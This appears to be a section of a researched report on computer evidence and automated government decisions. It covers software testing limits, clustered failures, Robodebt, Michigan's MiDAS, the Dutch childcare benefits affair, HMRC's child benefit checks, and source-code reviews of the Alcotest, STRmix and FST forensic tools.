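- **Where the money went.** The Post Office held surpluses that it could not attribute to anyone in a suspense account, and could credit them to its own profits after three years. Nobody has shown that this money came from the sub-postmasters' shortfalls. But Worden had argued that missing money must turn up somewhere, and he had overlooked this account.

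Much of this information was missing, so Fraser's alternative was more practical. He would look at the branch's transactions for the period, the evidence that a particular bug existed, and other possible causes of the discrepancy. He also said he would have refused to let a statistician give evidence. That seems too strict, because a statistician could have explained why Worden's calculation did not apply to the claimants.

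### What testing can show

A system's owner might try to avoid these difficulties by testing the software until the failure rate is negligible. There is a simple formula for how much a run of successful tests can prove. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

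(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. After 1,000,000, it is 3 in a million. At Horizon's volume of six million transactions a day, the first bound allows up to 18,000 failures a day and the second up to 18. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot show that.

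In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates demanded of some critical software. Showing by the 3/n rule that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Littlewood later joined Ladkin and colleagues in criticising the presumption in English law that computers work properly.

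The formula also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice:

- **The trials are independent.** Selling the same book of stamps a million times mostly tests the same few steps.
- **The trials match the conditions of use.** A test of ordinary sales would never have revealed the Dalmellington bug, which needed a cash transfer to an outreach branch and a second press of the Enter key.
- **Somebody notices each failure.** Bugs can "masquerade as normal behaviour", as Bentham's Gaze puts it. If testers notice only one failure in ten, the upper bound rises to 30/n.

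The software must also stay the same. Coyne understood that Horizon had gone through at least 19,842 software releases, any of which could have introduced a bug. One did introduce a bug that made a reversed transaction count twice in a branch's accounts. Fraser blamed Fujitsu for not properly testing that the new version still did what the old one had done.

### Why software failures cluster

A software defect is a wrong instruction, so it can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. At 14 branches, the Suspense Account bug repeated entries from 2010 in the same months of 2011 and 2012, although Worden treated its occurrence as random. A branch that the bug had already affected was far more likely than others to be affected again.

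One fault can also affect many places at once. Coyne asked the Post Office about a failed database copy that had led branches to report discrepancies in their cash and stock, and he gave the number of affected branches as 247. The CrowdStrike failure that Thimbleby cites was of the same kind but far larger.

Clustering matters in court because repeated shortfalls at one branch look like persistent theft. If false shortfalls were independent and hit one account in 10,000 each month, the chance of an account having one in each of three given months would be one in a trillion. But if the branch keeps meeting the conditions that trigger a defect, the second and third shortfalls are much more likely after the first, so the three should count for much less than three separate pieces of evidence.

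If many offices use the same AI model and it misreads a common type of document, it is likely to do so in every office that receives one. Human clerks make mistakes too, but different clerks tend to make different ones, so a colleague is more likely to notice them. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion, even if it words its answer differently. An AI model could make fewer mistakes overall than the clerks it replaces, but nearly all of its mistakes could disadvantage the same group of people.

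### When the general rate is good enough

For a simple, well-tested device, the general error rate is often enough to make a single result trustworthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a breath-testing machine gives a false positive once in every 10,000 tests of drivers under the limit, and that one in five drivers the police test is over it. Among 10,000 drivers tested, the machine would correctly catch about 2,000 and wrongly accuse fewer than one on average. Calling an expert to explain the machine at every trial would add very little.

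The result depends on whom the police test. If they tested everybody on the road and only one driver in 10,000 was over the limit, about half of the positive readings would be wrong. It also depends on the errors being independent, since a badly calibrated machine could be wrong about every driver that evening. The police can guard against that by testing the machine before and after, as the sergeant did at Widnes. A court can learn more about a driver's reading from those two checks than from the machine's general record.

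## What happened when automated systems raised debts and fraud findings without a court?

A benefits agency can usually demand money back or stop a payment without going to court. It sends a letter, and a tribunal looks at the evidence only if the recipient appeals. Whoever claims that a debt exists normally has to prove it, but this process lets an agency easily *reverse the burden of proof*, so that the recipient has to disprove the debt and loses by not replying. Computers sent out such demands by the thousand in the American state of Michigan from 2013 and in Australia from 2015.

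### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. The department had matched these records for years before Robodebt, but its officers used to pick out the 20,000 or so files a year that looked most like overpayments, then contact the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, according to the overview of a later Royal Commission into the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

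The tax figure did not fit the purpose. The law set a person's benefit by their actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for whatever period the employer had named, often the whole year. The department's system filled the gap by *income averaging*, which spreads the total evenly:

assumed fortnightly income = total reported pay ÷ number of fortnights in the period

This example uses invented amounts and a simplified benefit. A student works full time for 13 fortnights and earns A$2,000 in each. Her job ends, and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in that fortnight. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

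| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | $600 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Does not matter, as she claimed none | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The system finds an overpayment of 13 × $400 = $5,200, adds a 10% penalty and bills her for $5,720, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the same calculation would have put all her pay in the right fortnights and produced no debt, but employers only had to name the financial year.

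Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. On the website Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission singled out students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

The software also had ordinary defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or failed to match two versions of an employer's name and so counted the same earnings twice. Fixing these defects would not have removed the main fault, which was the averaging its designers intended.

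### Who had to prove what

The department expected people to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although it told them on its own website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

There is a reasonable argument for asking recipients first, since they know when they worked and the agency does not. But the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, and its officers had used them before Robodebt. Under the new scheme, it left that work to recipients, who had no such powers.

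The department also treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. In trials of the scheme in 2015, only about 40% of people got in touch. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, so a missing reply was weak evidence of whether the person owed anything. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Replying did not always prevent this, because some people correctly confirmed the annual total and the system then averaged it without warning them.

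The 10% penalty needed even more proof than the debt, because it was lawful only if the person had failed to report a change in income. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered what would justify the penalty.

### The legal advice and the Ombudsman

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

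By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into the scheme. Social Services gave him new advice from one of its own lawyers, who thought the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said the scheme had since changed to let people correct the figures. That was untrue, because the proposal had always included that step.

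The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, but on that question he had relied on what the scheme's owners told him. Ministers and officials quoted him to journalists, politicians and a Senate committee for the next two years. His report was another unverified assurance, and it was more persuasive than the Post Office's because it came from an outside investigation.

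Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the 2015 proposal. The investigators cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development. They did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

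### The decisions nobody appealed

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did succeeded. According to Justice Kyrou's speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging tax data could not prove a debt.

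The department did not appeal that decision or any of the others. It corrected the individual debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. In its defence, the department said that tribunal members disagreed with one another. They did, but an appeal to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, could have settled the disagreement. First-tier decisions were private, so the next person to appeal could not have known about Carney's. The reason given in a May 2018 recommendation against one appeal was that the appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Post Office had rejected an independent review of Horizon in 2010 for a similar reason.

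An outside law firm told Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Its advice stayed in draft and nobody acted on it. Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. Before the second case reached trial, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the case, and in November it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

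Kyrou believes that a replacement tribunal that had to publish significant rulings and could make departments attend would have addressed the problem by March 2017, though he admits that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An expert could have found this fault from the averaging rule and the wording of the statute alone.

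### What Robodebt cost

On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach (2026) approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* and stated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The government promised in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A first settlement added about $112 million in compensation, which claimants received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Evidence from the Royal Commission then allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay another $475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, The New Daily reported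 in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The litigation funder will receive $35 million of that. The settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the government had pursued, because Beach noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Ministers had defended the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money. They expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through matching income records. The forecast was based on treating a discrepancy as a likely debt, and did not account for officers having already reviewed the 20,000 most promising files for each year. The New Daily puts the eventual cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Some recipients had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the department did not collect the payslips that would have shown it.

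### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost US$47 million, handled claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Fraud is harder to prove than the debts alleged under Robodebt, because it requires dishonesty and a person can misreport income by accident.

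People who sued over MiDAS in a federal case, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, alleged that it reached a finding in these steps:

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's record with what employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. A person who had worked for only part of the quarter then seemed to have hidden income.
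2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped using once their benefits ended.
3. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or gave an answer the system counted against them, it issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

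With a penalty at that maximum, a claimant accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest.

MiDAS also appeared to have a serious problem importing data, according to records that the Detroit Free Press obtained and Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* described. The system often accused people without having all the information it needed. Even complete data would not have shown why a figure was wrong, so MiDAS could conclude that someone had lied only by treating a mismatch or an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

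### What the 93% measured

In December 2016 the state published a review of some of these cases, which found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure covered only findings made by the computer, so it does not apply to all 53,633. Government Technology put the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more.

The 93% is a share of actual accusations, unlike Worden's estimate for Horizon, which makes it much closer to what an accused person needs to know. The agency was also checking its own decisions, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Someone wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, because they could have received too much benefit through an honest mistake.

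The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went on to review about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year and confirmed the rest, so by its own judgment some of the fraud was real. In August it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that the review was complete and that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

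Appeals offered little protection while MiDAS was running. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state audit covered in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One lawyer complained to the station that people took time off work for hearings and learned on arrival that their cases had been dismissed. A dismissal ended the accusation against that person but, as in Australia, produced no ruling that could help anyone else.

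In autumn 2015, the agency promised that employees would double-check the computer's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) described a second audit the following April, which found that the agency still needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them. Without that explanation, an innocent person may not know which week or which employer to ask about.

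The main lawsuit, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was named after Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had seized. The state argued that he and others had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the time limit ran from the seizure of their money, not from the earlier fraud notice, so the case could continue. In July 2022 it ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The court was deciding whether the claim could proceed, so it did not determine how MiDAS had treated each person. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

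### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, unlike in Australia and Michigan, officials were in charge, but thousands of families still lost their childcare allowance and had to repay large sums. Putting officials back in charge may therefore not be enough to prevent such harm.

From 2012 the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs. These parents lost their childcare allowance without being told why, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). A parent who had underpaid by a small amount could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

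Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a risk classification model helped choose whom to investigate by scoring how likely applications were to be inaccurate, and that a civil servant carried out the extra checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be chosen for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

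A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a parent who had made a small mistake would still have lost everything. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, lists wrong choices in designing, applying and amending the law first among its conclusions. The inquiry also found that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that it was treating parents unlawfully, but her superiors did not act. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

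### Child benefit and the flights nobody took

In the more recent UK case, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had tested its method first. Child benefit normally goes only to people living in the UK. HMRC could not reliably find parents who had moved abroad, so it obtained Home Office records of air travel and looked for claimants who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

These records show intended journeys, and some people never take the flight. Others return by ferry, or fly into Dublin and drive home to Northern Ireland. One family appeared to have emigrated because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The Home Office had told HMRC not to rely on the data alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for evidence that a claimant still had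 a job in the UK before opening an enquiry.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available. HMRC used temporary workers, decided the employment check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes another change that HMRC noticed only later. The Home Office was now searching five years of travel instead of one, so some parents had to explain an absence from before their child was born.

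HMRC stopped the payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked for proof of residence. Most of the claimants had probably travelled to continental Europe, which meant they had to complete a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC's requested evidence included return tickets, which people who had cancelled their trips were unlikely to have. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported one MP's complaint that the government had "forced" families "to prove their innocence".

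The number of people wrongly affected grew as HMRC worked through the cases. It first told MPs that it had confirmed the eligibility of 3,673 of the 23,794 claimants, a figure quoted in The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. By January 2026 it had reinstated about 17,000 payments, according to Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The latest breakdown, from April 2026, is in the audit:

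| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
| Cleared by the employment check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

The two groups that HMRC cleared total 14,156 people, or 59%. This is lower than the January figure, but the two counts measure different things, because HMRC can resume a payment before it decides whether the person qualifies. Some people who had left the UK may have kept the benefit, because HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived there. The ineligible group may include parents who were entitled to the money, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply.

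Restoring the missing employment check, whose absence has received most of the blame, would have solved only part of the problem. Excluding the 5,327 people the check cleared, HMRC would still have opened 18,467 enquiries, and at least 8,829 of those, nearly half, would have been about eligible parents. Even in the pilot, which HMRC considered a success, 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments it stopped turned out to be eligible. The travel data was good enough for HMRC to decide whom to question, but not to stop payments before those people had answered.

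### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | UK child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | The averaging rule | Missing data, and a rule that took a mismatch as fraud | A harsh law and harsh enforcement, with a discriminatory risk model | Incomplete travel data, and a rule that stopped payment first |
| Who knew, and when | Government lawyers, in 2014 | Appeals were piling up by April 2015, and auditors reported in 2016 | An internal lawyer, by 2017 | HMRC and the Home Office knew the data's limits before the pilot |
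| Assurance | The Ombudsman's 2017 report | A promise in 2015 that staff would double-check | Court rulings that upheld the strict approach | A successful pilot |
| What the person had to prove | Their income in each fortnight, years later | That they had not lied | That they had met every condition | That they still lived in the UK |
| What stopped it | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | Staff checks, then the state's review | A change in the case law, then a parliamentary inquiry | Complaints, press reports and MPs, within about three months |

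None of the four cases was caused mainly by an ordinary software bug. Thorough testing of the Robodebt software would have confirmed that it correctly divided annual income by the number of fortnights, but nobody in charge was willing to say whether the law allowed a debt to be based on that average.

Agencies often answer criticism by pointing to human review. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff opened each enquiry, suspended the payment and judged the evidence. This was accurate but made little difference to eligible parents, because staff acted on the travel record without checking the employment record that might have contradicted it. Dutch civil servants could look at a family's documents, but they were enforcing a rule that turned small errors into large debts. A human check helps only if the official has other evidence to compare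 with the computer's output and is allowed to act on that evidence.

The savings argument is stronger in the British case than in the others. HMRC found more than 9,000 people who were no longer entitled to the benefit, and estimates that this phase saved £60 million, although it had hoped for £128 million in the first year. It paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. This sum is a poor measure of the harm, because HMRC paid only those who could show financial loss or distress, and it could not tell the auditors how long eligible parents had waited for their money.

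HMRC also stopped much sooner than the other agencies. It paused new enquiries at the end of October 2025, about two weeks after it recognised the problem, and commissioned an internal audit. When it restarted in March 2026, it checked employment records first, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. For a family with one child, that month costs HMRC about four payments of £27.05 to somebody who may have left the country.

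## What has been found when forensic software was opened to inspection?

Experts who read the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) of two American forensic tools found faults that ordinary testing had missed. They also overlooked some faults, and the failure that affected the most convictions was in how a police laboratory looked after its machines. Robodebt's fault was plain from its averaging rule, but a forensic tool's rules are in its source code, which manufacturers often keep secret.

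### From a breath or a swab to a number

A breath-testing machine turns an optical or chemical reading into a number. The Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger, takes both kinds of reading, measuring how much infrared light the alcohol in a breath absorbs and how the alcohol reacts in a fuel cell. A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings. The machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089% becomes 0.08%. It also measures a solution of known strength, so its readings can be checked against a correct value.

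*Probabilistic genotyping* software interprets DNA mixtures that are too faint or complicated for an analyst to read unaided. Several people may have handled a gun, the laboratory may fail to detect some of their DNA, and stray fragments can contaminate the sample. The program allows for all this and calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA data | the accused contributed) ÷ P(DNA data | an unknown person contributed instead)

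A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The program calculates one at each of several places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies them together. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Locus | Probability of the data if the accused contributed | Probability if an unknown person did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 |
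| C | 0.12 | 0.03 | 4 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The combined ratio is 10 × 5 × 4 × 0.1 = 20. By Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds, based on the other evidence, that the accused left DNA on the gun. It does not by itself make this 20 times more likely than not. If the odds were 1 to 100, they become 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%.

Likelihood ratios are harder to test than breath readings. A laboratory can mix the DNA of known people and check whether the program gives each of them a ratio above 1. But Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that specialists generally hold that there is no true value to check the ratio against.

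### The Alcotest's source code in New Jersey

Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine, in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case. The court appointed a retired judge to examine the machine. After four months of testimony he found it reliable, but Draeger, its manufacturer, had refused to release the source code, so he had to rely on "black box" tests, which compare a machine's results with known samples without looking at how it gets them. The Supreme Court saw considerable force in the argument that a machine's inner workings hardly matter if it always gets the known samples right.

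After Draeger joined *State v. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back so that the defendants could have the code analysed. Its 2007 order limited the analysis to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests, and told the defendants to name an independent software house if they wanted one. Two independent organisations examined the code.

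The most serious fault affected drivers who had to blow a third time because their first two breaths gave readings too far apart. Three breaths produce six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. This *buffer overflow* corrupted the second fuel-cell reading during the final calculation. These invented readings show what could happen:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
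| 1 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

The second and third breaths agree, so the correct result is the lowest of their four readings, 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08. But the machine skips that reading and uses the next lowest, 0.082, so it reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction without any other evidence of drunkenness.

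Draeger's own expert identified the fault, and the programmer, Shaffer, admitted causing it. Black-box tests would have missed it unless they included a third breath with the lowest reading in that one position. The court estimated that as many as 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third breath. Fewer did in practice, because the state had doubled the permitted gap between readings, a change the court also rejected.

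Past results could be corrected because the printout showed all six readings accurately. The court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every pending case that involved three breaths, and to put the calculation in evidence.

Shaffer also revealed an adjustment that neither independent reviewer had noticed. Fuel cells read too low as they age. When the machine detected that the fuel-cell reading was lower than the infrared reading for this reason, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two readings. With an infrared reading of 0.085, a fuel-cell reading of 0.079 could therefore rise to 0.0805, again enough to cross the limit. The court accepted the adjustment because it partly corrected a known underestimate, but acknowledged that it undercut Draeger's claim to offer two independent measurements. The state now had to recalibrate the machines every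 six months instead of every year.

A feature that should have shut the Alcotest down after a catastrophic error had been switched off, and the court ordered it back on. The defence expert claimed to have found thousands of other programming errors. The judges regarded these as matters of style or theory and ruled the machine's results admissible, with conditions. One condition required prosecutors to hand over twelve documents about the machine and its operation in every case. This made it easier for later defendants to challenge a result, because they did not need to suspect a particular fault to get the records.

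### Calibration failures in New Jersey and Massachusetts

Ten years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with an Alcotest fault that nobody could have found in the code. Staff calibrate the machine with solutions that must be at the right temperature. The court accepted that failing to check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards undermined the machine's reliability. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of an Alcotest reading, then learned that hers was among the results called into question, according to Justia's *New Jersey v. Cassidy*.

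The state still had to work out who else was affected. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the state to publish a redacted list of the tests so that people could find out whether an earlier conviction relied on one of them.

Massachusetts had a larger failure with a newer machine, the Alcotest 9510. Lindsay Hallinan's reading in 2013 was 0.23%, nearly three times the limit. Her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable, and she admitted facts sufficient for a guilty finding, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan*. But the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had failed to calibrate many of its machines properly and had withheld evidence that some results were unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 30,000 Drunk Driving Cases Marred by Police Misconduct*. Litigation over the machines exposed these problems,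 and in 2023 the court let Hallinan withdraw her admission.

The ruling covered about 27,000 people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted after breath tests between June 2011 and April 2019, Boston 25 News reported. The court presumed "egregious government misconduct" in all of their cases and excluded the tests, though many of the readings may have been right. It did not cancel the convictions, but GBH's *27,000 OUI convictions in doubt after huge SJC ruling* (2023) reports that these people can ask for a new trial. Someone who pleaded guilty has to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*.

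That requirement has made a difference. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) rejected one man's argument that courts should automatically reverse convictions like his, without asking whether the misconduct had affected the result. He had crashed his vehicle into a house and admitted drinking, so there was strong evidence against him apart from the breath test. Hallinan's case was less clear. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2024) noted that she too had shown signs of drinking, such as red and glassy eyes, but almost anyone would have given up contesting the charge after a reading of 0.23%.

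New Jersey has also adopted the 9510, whose reliability is at issue in a new case, *State v. Cunningham*. The approval of the 7110 in 2008 did not settle that question, because the judges expressly declined to rule on other models or their software. The New Jersey State Bar Association asked to take part in the case in its *NJSBA Brief in Support of Amicus Motion* (2025).

### STRmix and the Queensland cases

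STRmix is a probabilistic genotyping program developed by forensic scientists in Australia and New Zealand. In December 2014, Queensland's health department, which ran the state's DNA laboratory, reported a strange result in one case. The developers investigated without a court order, found a coding fault and issued a correction within a week.

The fault occurred only under an unusual combination of conditions. Analysts had to have treated the sample as a mixture from three or four people, including one known person, such as the victim, and at least one unknown person. The unknown person's DNA also had to be capable of matching the known person's, and the accused had to fit the sample at every locus. This combination could arise when analysts assumed more contributors than there were. According to STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developers had thought it very unlikely and had not specifically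 tested it.

Defence-side experts later told an American court that the fault had affected 60 Queensland cases and that the laboratory had to issue new ratios in 24 of them. STRmix (2021) replied that the changes were minor, affected only some of the 60 cases and were made before each case was heard. In some of the 24 reissued statements the ratio stayed the same, because Australian laboratories report nothing higher than 100 billion.

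The developers have an interest in calling the changes minor, but STRmix (2016) published before-and-after figures for six ratios that South Australia reissued. The largest change reduced one ratio from about 13 million to about 500,000, which would still be very strong evidence. Another fell from 2 to 1, which meant it went from slightly supporting the prosecution to not supporting it at all. South Australia and New Zealand found 22 affected calculations among more than 20,000, or about 0.1%. Queensland had far more trouble, which suggests that the fault depended on how a laboratory used the program.

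By May 2024, STRmix's developers had listed 15 coding faults that affected the ratio. One involved the "seed", the starting number for the program's random calculations, which STRmix calculated by multiplying together the day, hour, minute and second. The hour is zero between midnight and 1 a.m., so every analysis begun then had the same seed, zero. Tests run during office hours would not have revealed this. The developers corrected another fault, which could wrongly exclude a person whose DNA was in the sample, but accidentally reintroduced it in a later version.

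By 2021, experts for other parties had inspected STRmix's code three times under confidentiality terms. According to the developers, none of them found a fault that affected results, although the code contained some at the time. Of the 14 faults known by then, users or developers noticed three because of odd results and found the other 11 by separately recalculating the program's intermediate steps. For STRmix, independent recalculation therefore worked better for finding faults than reading the code.

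### The undisclosed function in New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's crime laboratory built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases starting in 2011. The laboratory refused to show anyone the code, even under a *protective order*, which lets the other side's experts read a document but forbids them from sharing it.

In 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York's crime lab to hand over the code for its DNA analysis software, FST, in the prosecution of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in his ex-girlfriend's apartment, where he was staying. FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, wrote that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned". In October 2017 Caproni made the code public at the request of ProPublica, whose report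 appears in Route Fifty as *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017).

The code contained a function that discarded data. At each locus, FST added up the frequencies of the detected genetic variants in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, FST left that locus out of the calculation without reporting it. In the invented example above, discarding locus D would raise the combined ratio from 20 to 200. On the laboratory's scale, support for the prosecution would go from "moderate" to "strong". Discarding locus A instead would lower the ratio to 2, weakening the prosecution's case.

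The laboratory had added the function in 2011, soon after it began using FST, when staff found a mathematical problem that could skew results. It ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. Eugene Lien, a manager at the laboratory, later said that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

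Matthews and colleagues, who included Adams and two defence lawyers, tested that claim by running FST with the function on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of the laboratory's own 439 validation samples. They then compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons. The function tended to raise the ratios for these people, and five results changed from correctly excluding someone to wrongly implicating them.

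However, their table of results shows that 23 comparisons wrongly implicated someone with the function on, and 23 did with it off. The function cleared about as many innocent people as it implicated, so it did not increase the total number of false matches in this test. It could still wrongly implicate a particular person, and neither that person nor the state commission would have known that FST was discarding data.

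None of this shows that any jury convicted the wrong person. The laboratory had replaced FST at the start of 2017 but still defended it when Caproni released the code. One state judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded FST results in two cases in 2014, before outsiders had read the code, and in two more in October 2017, because he doubted that scientists generally accepted the program. Almost every other judge had admitted FST results.

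### Trade secrets in *Pickett* and *Wakefield*

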